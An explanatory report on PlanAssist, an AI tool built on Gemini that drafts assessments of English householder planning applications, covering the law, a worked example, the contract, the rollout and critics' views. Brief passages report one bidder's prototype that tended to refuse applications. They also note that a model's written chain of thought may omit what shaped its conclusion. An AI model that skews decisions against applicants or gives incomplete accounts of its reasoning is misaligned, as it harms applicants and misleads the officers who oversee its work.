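# PlanAssist: Google DeepMind and the UK government's AI tool for planning applications

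## How a householder planning application is decided in England

PlanAssist is an AI tool, built on Google's Gemini models, that checks applications to alter or extend a home in England and drafts an assessment for the council officer handling the case. On 31 October 2026, Google DeepMind, one of its developers, reported that the tool cut the time officers spend assessing these applications by up to 58% (Larter and Thacker, *Speeding up planning decisions with AI*, 2026). Three councils had tested it by then, and the government is extending it to 12 more (GadgetBond, *UK rolls out Google DeepMind's PlanAssist AI for housing decisions*, 2026).

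### What needs permission, and who decides

An owner in England needs planning permission for "development", which under the Town and Country Planning Act 1990 means building or engineering work on land, or a material change in its use. Work that affects only the inside of a building is not development, so refitting a kitchen needs no planning permission, though work on a listed building may need a separate consent.

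Ministers have also granted permission in advance for many small projects across the country, through what are called permitted development rights. An owner who keeps within the limits on size and position can often build without telling the council, so the government's quarterly statistics, *Planning applications in England* (2026), leave these projects out for lack of data. Some of the rights require prior approval, in which the council checks a few listed matters instead of the whole scheme. Councils reported 5,200 prior approval applications between January and March 2026, of which 53% were for larger home extensions.

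Most other building work on a home needs a householder application, which is a request for planning permission to alter or extend a single home, or to put up something like a garage in its garden. Building a new house or splitting one into flats needs a different kind of application. A householder application goes to the local planning authority, usually the district, borough or unitary council, where a planning officer assesses and decides it. Committees of councillors don't decide these applications because of regulations made in 2026, according to Telford and Wrekin Council's *Scheme of delegation*.

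### The legal test

Under section 70 of the 1990 Act, the authority may grant permission, with or without conditions, or refuse it (section 70 is reproduced in Falmouth Town Council's *Planning Act sections amended to incorporate Neighbourhood Plans*, 2025). Section 70(2) requires the authority to have regard to the development plan, so far as the plan is material to the application, and to "any other material considerations". The development plan is the area's adopted planning policy, made up of the council's local plan, any neighbourhood plan that residents have approved and, in London, the mayor's plan.

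Section 38(6) of the *Planning and Compulsory Purchase Act 2004* gives the development plan priority. The authority must decide in accordance with the plan unless material considerations indicate otherwise. A scheme should therefore normally succeed if it complies with the plan and fail if it conflicts with it, but material considerations can justify the opposite decision in either case. Parliament passed a stricter test in 2023 that would require other considerations to "strongly" indicate otherwise, but it had not come into force by 14 May 2026.

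A material consideration is a matter that planning law requires or allows the decision-maker to weigh. Loss of daylight, overlooking and poor design are material considerations, but a fall in the value of the house next door and a dispute over who owns a fence are not. *Material considerations*, a note from the barristers' chambers 11KBW, explains that national planning policy is a material consideration even though it is not part of the development plan.

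The House of Lords said in *Tesco Stores v Secretary of State for the Environment* (1995) that whether a consideration is material is a question of law, while its weight is a matter of planning judgement for the authority, so long as it acts rationally. A court can therefore quash a permission because the officer ignored a material objection, but it will not normally intervene because the officer considered the objection and thought it minor.

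### One extension, from form to appeal

A hypothetical owner of a Victorian terraced house wants to build a single-storey kitchen extension five metres into the garden. The house is in a conservation area, which the council has designated for its special architectural or historic interest. Permitted development rights allow an extension of three metres at the back of a terraced house. Outside a conservation area, the owner could extend up to six metres with prior approval, but here the owner has to make a householder application.

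Some of the work that follows is clerical and some needs judgement. *Using AI to support planning decisions* (2026), a post from the housing ministry's digital team, MHCLG Digital, classes triage, finding policies and precedents, and flagging constraints as administrative, and leaves the balancing of competing considerations to the officer. This division is roughly right, though several steps involve some of both.

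Council staff first validate the application. They check that it contains the right form, the fee, a certificate of ownership, a site plan and scaled drawings, along with anything on the council's own list of requirements, which for a conservation area often includes a short heritage statement. This is clerical work that requires little judgement, but it can still be slow. MHCLG Digital's *Data-driven development management* (2026) describes how officers have to chase application details that arrive incomplete or are hard to understand.

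The statutory time limit for a decision also depends on validation. Under Article 34 of the *Town and Country Planning (Development Management Procedure) (England) Order 2015*, the limit runs from the day after the authority receives a valid application, and is eight weeks for a householder application and 13 weeks for a major development. BucksALC's *Gov.uk Update on Planning Practice Guidance April 11th, 2026* (2026) reproduces official guidance that still gives the eight-week limit. The government's guidance *Determining a planning application* allows the council and the applicant to agree a longer period in writing. Without such an agreement, the government's "planning guarantee" policy is that even a late decision on a non-major application should come within 16 weeks.

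Next, somebody looks up the address in the council's maps and registers to find any constraints, which are legal or policy restrictions attached to a site. Here the search finds the conservation area, but no protected tree and no article 4 direction, which is an order withdrawing permitted development rights from a particular street or district. This is clerical work if the records are in good order, but often they aren't. The government's press release of June 2026, *AI tool to slash planning decision times*, estimated that officers spend 250,000 hours a year checking old planning documents by hand.

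An officer must judge what a constraint means for the scheme. In a conservation area, the council has a statutory duty to pay special attention to the desirability of preserving or enhancing the area's character or appearance. A map cannot show whether a flat-roofed brick extension behind a Victorian terrace would do that.

Meanwhile the council consults the neighbours. For an ordinary householder application, the 2015 Order says it must either put up a site notice or write to the adjoining owners or occupiers. If it thinks the extension would affect the character or appearance of the conservation area, it must also advertise in a local newspaper and display a notice at or near the site. The minimum period for comments is 21 days from a site notice or neighbour letter, and the Order's general period for a newspaper notice is 14 days. Consultation therefore takes at least three of the eight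 weeks.

Suppose the next-door neighbour writes that the new wall would darken a dining room, and somebody across the back fence complains that the extension will lower the value of their house. Officers must consider such representations. Quinn (2026), in *Campaign Pack*, reminded Liberal Democrat councillors that this duty still applied after the committee changes of 31 October 2026. Sending out the letters is clerical work, and so is most of the sorting of replies. But setting aside the point about house prices means applying the law on material considerations, and a summary that reduces the other letter to "concerns about light" omits which room and which window would be affected.

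The officer then visits the site. No general rule requires this, but the drawings don't show everything. In this case the neighbour's garden is half a metre lower than the applicant's, so a wall three metres high on the plans would stand about three and a half metres above the neighbour's patio. The officer also sees that two other houses in the row already have rear extensions, one of them ugly. The officer has to notice these details before judging how much they matter.

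The officer can now compare the scheme with planning policy. *How we're building AI to help fix the English planning system* (Maltby and Leow, 2026) describes a long list of policies and precedents, from neighbourhood plans up to the National Planning Policy Framework, as well as checks for overshadowing, parking problems and breaches of environmental rules. Finding the relevant policies is largely a search task. For example, the search might produce a local plan policy that rear extensions must be subordinate to the original house and must not cause an unacceptable loss of light to neighbours.

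Many councils add a 45-degree guideline to such a policy. The officer draws a 45-degree line from the middle of the neighbour's nearest main window and sees whether the extension crosses it. Anyone with the drawings can check this. The five-metre wall extends well past the line, and a four-metre wall would still cross it, but by less.

The policy forbids an "unacceptable" loss of light, but the guideline doesn't define that word. Because no article 4 direction applies, the owner could also build a three-metre extension without applying for planning permission, and that would block some of the neighbour's light too. Planners call this the fallback position, and it can be a material consideration if the owner has a real prospect of using it. It is then fairer to compare the proposal with that extension than with an empty garden. The officer decides that five metres is too much given the drop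 in levels, but that four would be acceptable with a lower roof. The owner sends amended drawings.

The officer writes all this up in an officer report, which describes the site and the proposal, summarises the comments, works through the policies and gives the reasons for the decision. Much of the text is routine and could come from the last report on a similar house, but the reasoning has to stand up to a challenge. 11KBW cites a 2024 High Court case involving Mid Suffolk council in which the judge found no prescribed format for reasoning under section 38(6). The decision-maker had to apply the test in substance, and failure to mention a factor did not by itself prove that they had overlooked it.

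The council grants permission with conditions. The owner must start within three years, build according to the amended drawings and use brick that matches the house. Adding standard conditions like these is close to clerical work, but choosing an unusual one, such as obscured glass in a particular side window, requires judging what harm it would prevent. Under Article 35 of the 2015 Order, the decision notice must give full reasons for each condition. If the council refuses permission, the notice must give full reasons for the refusal and list the relevant development plan policies.

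Had the council refused, the owner could have appealed within 12 weeks to the Planning Inspectorate (2026), the national body that decides planning appeals in England. An inspector would have considered the application afresh, usually from written evidence and a site visit. An applicant can also appeal if the council misses its deadline. The neighbour with the dark dining room cannot appeal against a grant of permission and can only ask the High Court to review whether the council acted lawfully. That is expensive, and the court does not reconsider the planning merits.

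### How many applications there are

District-level planning authorities received 315,900 applications for planning permission in the year ending March 2026, 5% fewer than the year before, according to *Planning applications in England*. The count covers applications for full and outline permission, for approval of details left open by an outline permission, and for changes to conditions. The ministry does not break this count down by type of application, but it does break down decisions. Authorities made 298,100 decisions that year, of which 151,900 (51%) were on householder applications. They approved 90% of these, and decided 93% within eight weeks or a longer period agreed with the applicant.

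The tool's backers give different figures. In its June 2026 press release, the government put the number at "around 350,000" applications a year, without specifying the year or defining what it counted. The official total has been lower than that for some time. Its 5% fall to 315,900 implies about 332,000 in the year ending March 2025. Maltby and Leow, who work for Faculty, the AI firm developing the tool with Google, give 326,200, also without a year. This appears to be the official total for a slightly earlier period. Authorities received 329,700 applications in the year to June 2025, according to the September 2025 edition of *Planning applications in England*, and the December 2025 edition shows 78,800 in the following quarter, down 3% from a year earlier. These figures imply about 327,300 for the year to September 2025, close enough to Faculty's figure that later revisions could explain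 the difference.

In November 2026 MHCLG Digital put the number at more than 500,000 a year, also without defining it. Presumably the larger total includes requests that are not in the official count of planning permissions, such as consent to alter a listed building or to prune a protected tree.

The householder share of decisions, 51%, is harder to reconcile with other sources. *AI tool to slash planning decision times* puts householder applications at "nearly 70%" of planning applications each year, and Maltby and Leow give 70% for "small scale renovations". Counting applications instead of decisions can explain only a little of the gap. Authorities received about 17,800 more applications than they decided in the year to March 2026, and even if all of those had been householder applications, the share would be only about 54%.

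In its June post, MHCLG Digital wrote that "householder and other planning applications" make up around 70% of a planning officer's workload. That wording may help explain why the figure differs from the 51%, since it covers more than householder applications and workload is not the same as the number of cases. If workload means hours, 70% seems high, because a housing estate takes far more of an officer's time than a loft conversion. None of these sources shows how the 70% was calculated. The 51% has a stated year and definition, so it is the better guide to how much of a council's caseload a tool for householder applications could reach.

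## What PlanAssist is and how it handles an application

PlanAssist started as a government tender in autumn 2025, under the name Augmented Planning Decisions (APD). The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) ran the tender for the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government (MHCLG), which funds the tool. The idea came from DSIT's Incubator for AI (i.AI), a team of engineers that builds AI tools for public services. i.AI had already made Extract, a tool that turns old planning documents and maps into data. Hall (2025) told the shortlisted bidders in *Augmented Planning Decisions (APD) Solution Procurement* that the requirements for APD came from that work, and that officials had not consulted suppliers about them beforehand.

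### The tender and the contract

Planning Portal's *Planning news* (2025) reported in November that the tender was worth £10 million. Thirty-five suppliers applied, and DSIT invited five of them to bid. Each of the five had to build a working prototype at its own expense and present it in Whitehall in mid-January 2026. The presentation counted for 40% of the marks.

DSIT gave the bidders 60 planning cases with verified answers. They had to report how many cases their prototype failed to finish, how many it decided correctly, and how many it decided correctly with the right reasoning. The last count probably matters most to an officer, who has to defend the reasons as well as the result. At the end of each session, officials picked three new cases for the prototype to process live. This very small sample was the only test on unfamiliar applications, since the bidders had the other 60 cases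 throughout the build and could tune their prototypes to them. Planners and other experts judged the prototypes together, according to MHCLG Digital.

Google Cloud won the contract on 5 February 2026, ahead of AtkinsRéalis, Cognizant, Endava and PA Consulting. The contract runs from 17 February 2026 to 17 May 2028 and can be extended by one year. The award notice, DSIT's *MHCLG Augmented Planning Decisions* (2026), lists its value as £6,906,513 without VAT and £8,287,815.60 with VAT. Dezeen's *UK government hires Google to develop AI planning tool* gives the value without VAT, as £6.9 million, while the government's June press release, *AI tool to slash planning decision times*, gives it with VAT, as £8.2 million.

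The notice also suggests a source for the government's claim that householder applications make up nearly 70% of the total. They account for 51% of decisions in official statistics. DSIT wanted the tool to start with householder applications and then handle other types in the "other" category, which covers everything that is neither major nor minor development and which DSIT put at 69% of planning applications. Householder applications are the largest part of that category, but it also includes changes of use and advertisement consents. Dezeen applied the 69% to householder developments alone, and the government probably made the same mistake.

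DSIT set a target of cutting processing time from eight weeks or more to about four, with "near-instant decisions" on straightforward applications as a long-term aim. The target excludes anything software cannot be expected to affect, including the 21-day consultation and the site visit.

The draft contract that Hall sent to bidders let the government end the contract on 30 days' notice after the alpha phase, which tests a prototype, the beta phase, which tries a working service with real users, or the later support phase. The reasons could include councils losing interest, a product that was not ready, or benefits too small to justify the next phase. The draft did not cap the supplier's profit.

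Under the same draft, the government would own what the supplier built specifically for planning, including the officer's screens, the logic for processing applications, the algorithms for interpreting policy and any training data made from planning decisions. The supplier would own any changes to the underlying language models. The ministry wanted this ownership because it planned to distribute the tool through Open Digital Planning, a community of more than 200 planning authorities that share software. With this ownership, a future government could in principle keep the planning-specific parts and switch to another company's model, though it would have to retest the whole tool.

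Google Cloud holds the contract, and the award notice lists Google DeepMind and Faculty as associated organisations. MHCLG's Digital Planning Programme develops the tool with i.AI, which Hall described as leading the project. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, co-develops the tool, which runs on Google's Gemini models. Faculty, the delivery partner, designs the tool with the councils and helps them use it. Its director of public services, Paul Maltby, was previously the ministry's chief digital officer. In their accounts from June 2026, the partners do not explain how the three companies divide the engineering.

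### The kitchen extension, step by step

The two most detailed accounts of the workflow also date from June 2026, when MHCLG Digital still expected the prototype to "change significantly". They are *Unlocking UK house-building with AI-accelerated planning* (Larter and Thacker, 2026) and an account by Maltby and Leow. Both describe planned features as well as working ones, so the version councils had by the autumn may differ in places.

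The application for the five-metre kitchen extension in the conservation area arrives as a form and a set of drawings. The tool extracts the main facts about the site and the proposal, checks the applicant's details against local maps, and flags gaps. It might report that the heritage statement is missing, or that the form gives the depth as 4.5 metres while the floor plan shows five. It puts all of this on one screen, so the officer does not have to open each file. Planning Portal, which runs the national service for submitting applications, planned to introduce its own AI validation during 2026, so applicants may fix some of these gaps before the application reaches the council.

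The tool then looks for the constraints and policies that apply. For this house, it should flag the conservation area and find the national policy on heritage and the local plan policy on rear extensions and neighbours' light. MHCLG Digital says the tool also finds precedents. The two other houses in the row with rear extensions would be obvious candidates, if the software can search the council's records of those cases.

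For each policy, the tool gives a provisional assessment of whether the scheme complies, with a citation the officer can check. Maltby and Leow describe a step-by-step analysis in which the officer can click on any item to see the information behind it. For the policy on neighbours' light, the officer might see a finding that the extension conflicts with it, a reference to the council's 45-degree guideline, and the drawing that supplied the five-metre depth. If the tool has taken the wrong number from the drawing, the officer can spot the mistake quickly.

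Citations are less help when the application leaves something out. If the drawings do not show the half-metre drop to the neighbour's garden, which the officer would see on the site visit, the tool cannot account for it. Its analysis could then understate the harm even if every citation is correct.

The neighbours' comments arrive over at least three weeks, so the tool cannot finish this part of the work on the first day. It picks out the main objections from the individual letters. A good summary here would keep the detail that the wall would darken a dining room and set aside the complaint about house prices. To set that complaint aside, the tool has to apply a legal distinction as well as summarise. DSIT's specification asked for this, listing "identifying material considerations" among the analytical work the tool should support.

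The tool then writes a first draft of the officer report, including the reasons and proposed conditions. It recommends that the officer approve the application, approve it with conditions or refuse it. For the five-metre extension, it might recommend refusal because of the loss of light.

In the example, though, the officer instead asked the owner for a four-metre extension with a lower roof. Maltby and Leow do not include a request for changes among the tool's recommendations. Officers often settle small applications by requesting changes, so a draft that recommends refusal could be a worse starting point than it looks, even if it analyses the original drawings correctly. Once the owner sends amended drawings, the officer would want the tool to repeat its checks with the new depth. It might then recommend approval with conditions.

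The officer can add to the draft, rewrite the reasoning or overrule the recommendation, and remains responsible for the decision. In their June post, Larter and Thacker wrote that officers "review every line the tool generates", which describes how officers should work. Neither they nor Maltby and Leow mention a feature that would enforce this review, such as requiring the officer to open each citation before signing off the report.

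MHCLG Digital leaves the balancing of competing considerations to the officer. DSIT's award notice went further, listing "planning balance evaluation" and "decision reasoning" among the processes the tool should assist with. The notice seems closer to what the developers describe. A draft that gives reasons and recommends refusal already contains a provisional balance between the neighbour's light and the owner's wish for a bigger kitchen. The officer starts with that balance on the screen but can reject it.

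The prototype also records its work at every step, which Larter and Thacker say gives a "robust audit trail" for every decision. For the kitchen extension, a useful log would show which policies the tool found, what it concluded about each one, and which parts of the draft the officer changed. The June post does not specify what the log contains, how long councils will keep it, or whether applicants and objectors will be able to see it.

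Larter and Thacker also say that the record creates "a clear chain of thought". The term usually means the reasoning that a language model writes out before it answers. This reasoning is less reliable as evidence than a list of the documents that the software opened, because the model generates it like any other output and can leave out something that affected its conclusion. An officer or a court could use it to find weak points in an assessment, but should not treat it as a complete account of how the tool reached its conclusion.

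### How Gemini and the agents do this

Gemini is a multimodal model, meaning it can take in images as well as text. Such a model typically divides an image into small patches and text into pieces of words, then converts each patch or piece into a list of numbers. This lets it process a drawing and a written policy together. It can relate images to text because its training included large amounts of both. It writes its answer one piece of a word at a time.

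Ordinary text-recognition software could find "5.0m" on the floor plan of the kitchen extension, but it could not determine whether this was the depth of the new room or the width of the garden. A multimodal model can usually do so from the position of the dimension line and the labels around it.

Something that has no written dimension, such as the 45-degree line from the neighbour's window, is harder to measure. A model could estimate from the image where the line meets the new wall, or it could extract the coordinates and pass them to conventional software that does the geometry exactly. The June accounts do not specify which method PlanAssist uses. The method would matter when a few centimetres decide whether the extension crosses the line.

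Maltby and Leow describe the system as "a team of AI agents" that does administrative work in the background for each officer. An agent is a model that works in a loop with other software. Developers give it a task and tools, such as a document search or a map lookup. The model chooses a tool, the software runs it and returns the result, and the model uses the result to choose its next step, until it has enough information to finish the task.

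An agent that checks the kitchen extension against policy might start with the facts that another agent took from the drawings. It could search the local plan for rear extensions and find the policy on loss of light, which refers to separate design guidance. It would then find the 45-degree guideline in that guidance, compare it with the drawings and write up a finding with its sources. Meanwhile, other agents could check the form or summarise letters. Faculty has described these jobs only in outline, so this example illustrates how such agents generally work.

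Splitting the work lets the developers write narrower instructions for each agent and test each one separately, but one agent's mistake can spread to the others. If the first agent reads the depth as three metres instead of five, the policy check will probably find no problem with the neighbour's light, and the draft report will recommend approval. The officer then has to correct the depth at its source and run the later steps again, since editing only the final paragraph would leave the other errors in place.

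The June accounts do not name the version of Gemini or explain how the tool finds the right policies. One common method is to give the model whole documents to read, which is thorough but slow and expensive when a council has hundreds of pages of policy. The other is to search an index and give the model only the passages that seem relevant, which is cheaper but can miss some. If the search found the policy on loss of light but missed the design guidance, the tool would not apply the 45-degree guideline, and the officer would see no sign of the omission.

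It is also unclear how far the developers have trained the model on planning decisions. The draft contract covered the ownership of "planning-specific fine-tuning", meaning extra training of a general model on planning material, but did not require any. Osley (2026) reported in *AI planning tool had 'personality' bent on rejecting applications* that Camden has supplied the project with about 100 recently decided householder applications "to aid development of the tool". The developers could use these as test cases, as examples for the model to follow or as training data. The choice matters for any later evaluation because a tool tends to look better on cases its developers used to build it.

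### Extract and the data the tool needs

A map lookup can only find constraints that somebody has turned into data. The boundary of the conservation area around the Victorian terrace might exist only as an ink line on a paper map from the 1970s. Extract, which i.AI built with Gemini, is meant to solve this problem. *UK government harnesses Gemini to support faster planning decisions* (Larter, 2025) describes how it handles blurry maps and handwritten notes. i.AI's own page, *Extract*, also lists paper files and microfiche.

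Extract has to work out where an old map belongs on a modern one. It does this with ground control points, which are places that appear on both maps, as MHCLG's *A year of transforming England's planning system* (2025) illustrates. A road junction or the corner of a church would serve. In the simplest version of the method, a point at position (x, y) on the scan has map coordinates

X = ax + by + c
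Y = dx + ey + f

The six unknown numbers, a to f, account for the scan's position, rotation, scale and any even stretching. Each matched point gives two equations, so three points that are not in a straight line are enough to find all six. Extra points provide a check. If a fourth junction lands 20 metres from its true position, one of the matches is probably wrong or the paper has warped. The software can then use the six numbers to convert the whole ink line into coordinates and test whether a given house is inside it. A terraced house may be only five metres wide, so a boundary ten metres out would put the wrong houses in the conservation area.

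The early trials were in Hillingdon, Westminster, Exeter, and Nuneaton and Bedworth. Hall wrote that a document that used to take one or two hours took minutes with Extract. The government released the tool to every English council in June 2026, after trials in about 20 authorities. It expects Extract to cut the average council's manual work by around 255 hours, from more than 500. Larter and Thacker describe this as a yearly saving, but the government's press release gives no period.

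These figures are hard to fit together. Cutting the time per document from an hour or more to a few minutes should save much more than half of the total, unless staff spend many of the remaining hours finding the documents and checking the results. Counting the saving every year is also odd, since a council only needs to digitise each old map once. And if all 317 authorities saved 255 hours a year, the total would be about 81,000 hours, roughly a third of the 250,000 hours that the government says officers spend checking old documents by hand. The 255 hours is best read as a forecast from the trials, not a saving that councils have already made.

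The government wants councils to use Extract to publish three national datasets, covering conservation areas, protected trees and article 4 directions. MHCLG's *Extract is here* (2026) quotes Mike Kiely, chair of the Planning Officers Society, calling it "a game changing tool" because it gets data out of PDFs. Hall presented APD as a way to show what digitised planning data could do when combined with advanced AI. PlanAssist would benefit directly from the three datasets, but they only help with constraints. To assess the kitchen extension, it also needs the wording of the local plan, the design guidance and, for precedents, the council's past decisions.

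### The rollout

Alpha testing began in May 2026 with Barnet, Camden and Dorset, which had all volunteered. MHCLG chose them because they differ in their planning environments and computer systems. Barnet and Camden are London boroughs, while Dorset covers a large rural area. The number of councils due to join them and the date for a national rollout have changed several times.

| Date and source | Trial councils | National rollout |
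|---|---|---|
| December 2025, Hall | 12, once the ministry had accepted the beta version | The other 305 authorities by April 2028 |
| June 2026, MHCLG Digital | The first three, then nine more for 12 months | Possibly in 2027, depending on the evidence |
| June 2026, *AI tool to slash planning decision times* | The first three, then up to 10 more later in 2026 | From 2027, if the trials succeed |
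| End of October 2026, reported by Osley | 15 in total | An offer to every English council by the end of 2027 |

The government announced the expansion to 15 councils alongside the 58% figure. The 12 newcomers include Lambeth and Westminster, which had already tried Extract. The expansion is slightly larger than either of the June plans allowed for. The national plan changed more. In June it still depended on the results of the trials, but by the end of October it had a deadline.

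That deadline leaves little time to learn from the larger trial. In June, MHCLG Digital planned to test the tool with the extra councils for 12 months. If that plan still holds, and the new councils started in November 2026, the trial would finish weeks before the government is due to offer the tool to every council. The ministry could act on interim results, and councils could decline the offer. Still, the remaining 302 authorities would have to decide with little evidence from a completed trial, and those that accepted would need to train their officers and connect the tool to their systems.

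The date of the beta phase is also uncertain. The tender allowed nine months for it, with acceptance in April 2027. In October 2026, Camden said it expected to use PlanAssist on live applications in the beta phase, but nobody had set a date for this. A nine-month beta that began in January 2027 would run until the end of September, leaving three months before the deadline for the national offer.

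## The main views of the tool

Most of the public statements about PlanAssist date from June 2026, about a month after testing began. The government announced the prototype on the same day as the national release of Extract, which deals with old maps and PDFs, and some of the people who welcomed the news were talking mainly about Extract. The more sceptical comments came at a London Assembly hearing in October.

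### The case for the tool

Supporters of the tool argue that paperwork slows planning decisions. In June, Matthew Pennycook, as housing and planning minister, blamed "cumbersome paper-based processes" for taking up expert officers' time and delaying even routine applications. Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, said in *AI tool to slash planning decision times* that councils face "a mountain of paperwork". Ian Murray, as minister for data and modern digital government, said that people adding a bedroom or converting a loft shouldn't wait months for a straightforward decision.

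Maltby and Leow add that officers' effort depends little on what is at stake. An officer has to check a new window against the same tiers of policy as a housing estate. Maltby and Leow accept that factories, business parks and estates "rightly need thorough analysis", but think approving a garage conversion should be simpler. The 90% approval rate for householder applications fits this view, since most of those checks end in permission.

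The case also depends on MHCLG Digital's distinction between clerical work and judgement. On this view, automating the clerical work could even improve the officer's judgement. If the tool finds the 45-degree guideline for the kitchen extension in a minute, the officer has more time to visit the neighbour's patio and notice the drop in levels. MHCLG Digital also expects more consistent decisions and more time for officers to discuss proposals with residents. Planners who had started testing the prototype told the ministry that they valued it for job satisfaction as much as for efficiency.

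Supporters differ slightly on how councils should use the time saved. Marc Warner, chief executive of Faculty and chief technology officer of Accenture, said councils would have more time for big infrastructure projects. Naisha Polaine, Barnet's executive director for growth, wanted to use the time to make quicker decisions for residents, and expected this to help the borough meet its housebuilding targets. Ross Houston, the Barnet councillor responsible for homes and regeneration, also stressed householder applications, and said the borough had one of the busiest planning departments in the country.

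Time that officers spend on loft conversions leaves them less for housing estates, but if the tool saved enough time, they would have time for both. As a hypothetical example, saving two hours on each of the 151,900 householder decisions that authorities made in the year to March 2026 would free about 300,000 hours, roughly what 190 full-time officers work in a year.

Urbanist Architecture's *Will AI really speed up planning applications?* (2026), a guide from an architecture practice, notes that use of PlanAssist will be voluntary under the government's plan and that the national offer is subject to further testing. A council that found the drafts unhelpful could go back to writing its own. MHCLG Digital acknowledges that planners and the public have concerns about AI in public services, and says that experts, including the Planning Inspectorate, are helping to make sure the tool handles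 policies, precedents and constraints correctly.

Google DeepMind has a wider ambition as well. Larter and Thacker hope the work will become a model for other governments.

### Support with conditions

MHCLG's *Coverage of AI planning tools announcement* (2026) lists the Royal Institute of British Architects (RIBA), the Royal Town Planning Institute (RTPI), the Digital Task Force for Planning and the Planning Officers Society among those that welcomed the June news. Their published statements are more specific than that list suggests, and some concern only Extract.

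In a statement on the use of AI on planning applications, RIBA's president, Chris Williamson, cited research from late 2025 in which 80% of architecture practices reported significant project delays because of planning backlogs, and more than 10% had abandoned projects. He therefore welcomed the government's "willingness to experiment" with AI, but called for architects and planners to keep "critical human oversight" so that design quality stays high. This would give architects a part in the checking, in addition to the planning officer's sign-off.

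The RTPI, the professional body for planners, set out its position in *AI tool for planning must support, not replace planners’ discretion* in June 2025, when the government announced Extract. The RTPI's chief executive, Victoria Hills, welcomed faster administration but said that planning decisions involve subjective and creative considerations, for which AI is no substitute for professional advice, common sense and emotional intelligence. Hills also saw no value in faster processing if it led to poor development. The RTPI took the same position on the Google tool shortly before the trials began, according to AI Directory's summary of a *Financial Times* report.

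The Planning Inspectorate was more reserved. Graham Stallwood, its interim chief executive, said only that it was "following closely" the work on both tools, and that under its own guidance people remain responsible for what AI generates. The Inspectorate has reason to be careful about endorsing PlanAssist, because its inspectors may have to decide appeals against refusals that the tool first drafted.

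Urbanist Architecture says responsibility requires officers to have the time, competence and authority to challenge a draft. It says they should look for what the draft has left out as closely as they check what it concludes. The practice, which prepares applications for clients, also warns them that a weak application may be refused faster if the tool exposes problems sooner.

Other supporters care most about the data. Mike Kiely, chair of the Planning Officers Society, which represents council planners, welcomed the June announcement as a step in digital planning. The only tool he named was Extract, so he supported the groundwork without saying what the Society thought of software that recommends decisions. Wei Yang, chief executive of the Digital Task Force for Planning, also spoke about Extract and called high-quality, standardised data "essential for a modern planning system". Sarah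 McLaughlin, speaking for the association of council directors responsible for planning and transport, welcomed digital tools in general without naming either tool.

Duncan Brown, whom the consultancy TPXimpact quotes in its account of a forum on AI in planning, said that with the right data, AI tools could cut the time needed to assess an application from six and a half days to one and a third. But only "a very small proportion of councils" had that data.

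If Brown is right, councils need to organise their records before they can expect much from PlanAssist. Urbanist Architecture reports that the 2026 Budget committed the government to making councils digitise and publish key planning documents by the end of 2027. That is also the deadline for offering PlanAssist to every council, so some councils could get the tool before they have finished preparing the data it needs.

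### The doubts, and the London Assembly's investigation

Several of the doubts were raised at the London Assembly, the elected body that scrutinises the Mayor of London. Its Planning and Regeneration Committee examines planning and development in the capital and leads scrutiny of the Mayor's London Plan (Open Council Network, *Planning and Regeneration Committee*). James Small Edwards chaired the committee in September 2026 (London Assembly, 2026). Its inquiry, *How is AI being used in planning in London?* (2026), covers much more than PlanAssist. The committee can question witnesses and make recommendations, but it cannot stop a borough from using the tool.

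Osley reported on the October hearing. Kiely gave evidence, as did Lauren Andres, a professor at University College London's Bartlett School of Planning, and Nissa Shahid, who leads on digital town planning at the engineering firm Arup. Chris de Gruben, head of property at the consultancy Artefact, also spoke.

The committee planned to question Theo Blackwell, City Hall's chief digital officer, and planners from Barnet, Lambeth, Ealing and Greenwich in the week of 23 November. Barnet has tested PlanAssist since May and Lambeth is one of the 12 new trial councils, while Ealing and Greenwich are outside the trial. On 25 November, the London Assembly confirmed in *AI planning tools rolled out across London boroughs* (2026) that the investigation would continue.

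At the October hearing, Kiely warned that AI systems could "overpromise and underdeliver". This is compatible with his welcoming Extract in June, because staff can check Extract's output against the original map. Assessing an extension is harder, because the tool's output includes provisional judgements that planners might dispute. Kiely had also seen one bidder's prototype during the tender and found that it tended to refuse applications.

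Andres had a different worry, which would remain even if the software worked well. She told the committee that AI might favour people with "better access to IT and AI skills", because they could influence the algorithm. In the kitchen extension example, an owner with a good AI tool could test the drawings against the local plan before applying and write the heritage statement in the language of the relevant policies. The neighbour, who wrote a short letter about a dark dining room, might not know that a policy on loss of light exists. If PlanAssist responds better to documents written in policy language, the owner gains an advantage unrelated to the merits of the extension.

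De Gruben described a product that shows how far this could go, Artefact's "virtual planning committees". Artefact has built one for every local authority, modelling what individual councillors care about, so that a developer can enter a scheme and see the likely result. Committees no longer decide householder applications, so this would not help the owner of the terraced house. But a company could try to build a similar model of a council's officers, or of the software they use.

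*Planning --- The War of the AI Tools?*, by the Guildford Society, a civic society in Surrey, mentions faster decisions, savings in officers' time and better planning data as benefits of digitising records. It calls the Google-built tool the "even more ambitious" next phase.

Benali Hamdache, a Green Assembly member and Islington councillor, was concerned about staffing. Planning fees were due to rise in December 2026, and he told the hearing that when he asked Islington's planning department how it hoped to spend the extra income, the answer "was technology rather than people". Islington is not one of the 15 trial councils, so his remark was about a wider choice that planning departments face.

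That choice is important to the case for PlanAssist, because officers can spend their saved hours on larger schemes only if they keep their jobs. A council under financial pressure could instead leave a post empty when someone retires, arguing that the software has reduced the workload. The tool would then save money without giving anyone more time to work on a housing estate. Hamdache also worried about how AI would handle controversial work such as Islington's search for Gypsy, Roma and Traveller sites, where councils may hold much more sensitive data. PlanAssist does not do that kind of work.

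UNISON, the UK's largest union, has made a similar argument about staffing for longer. When the government promised 300 extra planning staff and more use of AI, UNISON (2025) said that councils would need almost three times as many recruits. A year later, the union found that one in 10 council planning posts in England was vacant. In *Planning staff shortages threaten 1.5 million homes target, warns union*, Eichler (2026) reported the union's warning that some applications were queuing just to be registered. Mike Short, UNISON's head of local government, said in the Morning Star's *Council planning job vacancies make Labour’s new homes target ‘almost impossible’* that councils "don't have enough planners" to process applications quickly and effectively.

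The union does not oppose AI as such. *Artificial Intelligence and its Impact on Local Government Workers* (2025), a motion passed by its local government conference, accepts that AI can take over repetitive tasks and free staff for more rewarding ones, which is close to the ministry's argument. But UNISON's *AI must be used to enhance public services, not replace workers* (2025) says that employers must not use the technology to "cut corners, costs and human input", and that workers should have a real say in how it develops. Both statements are about public services in general.

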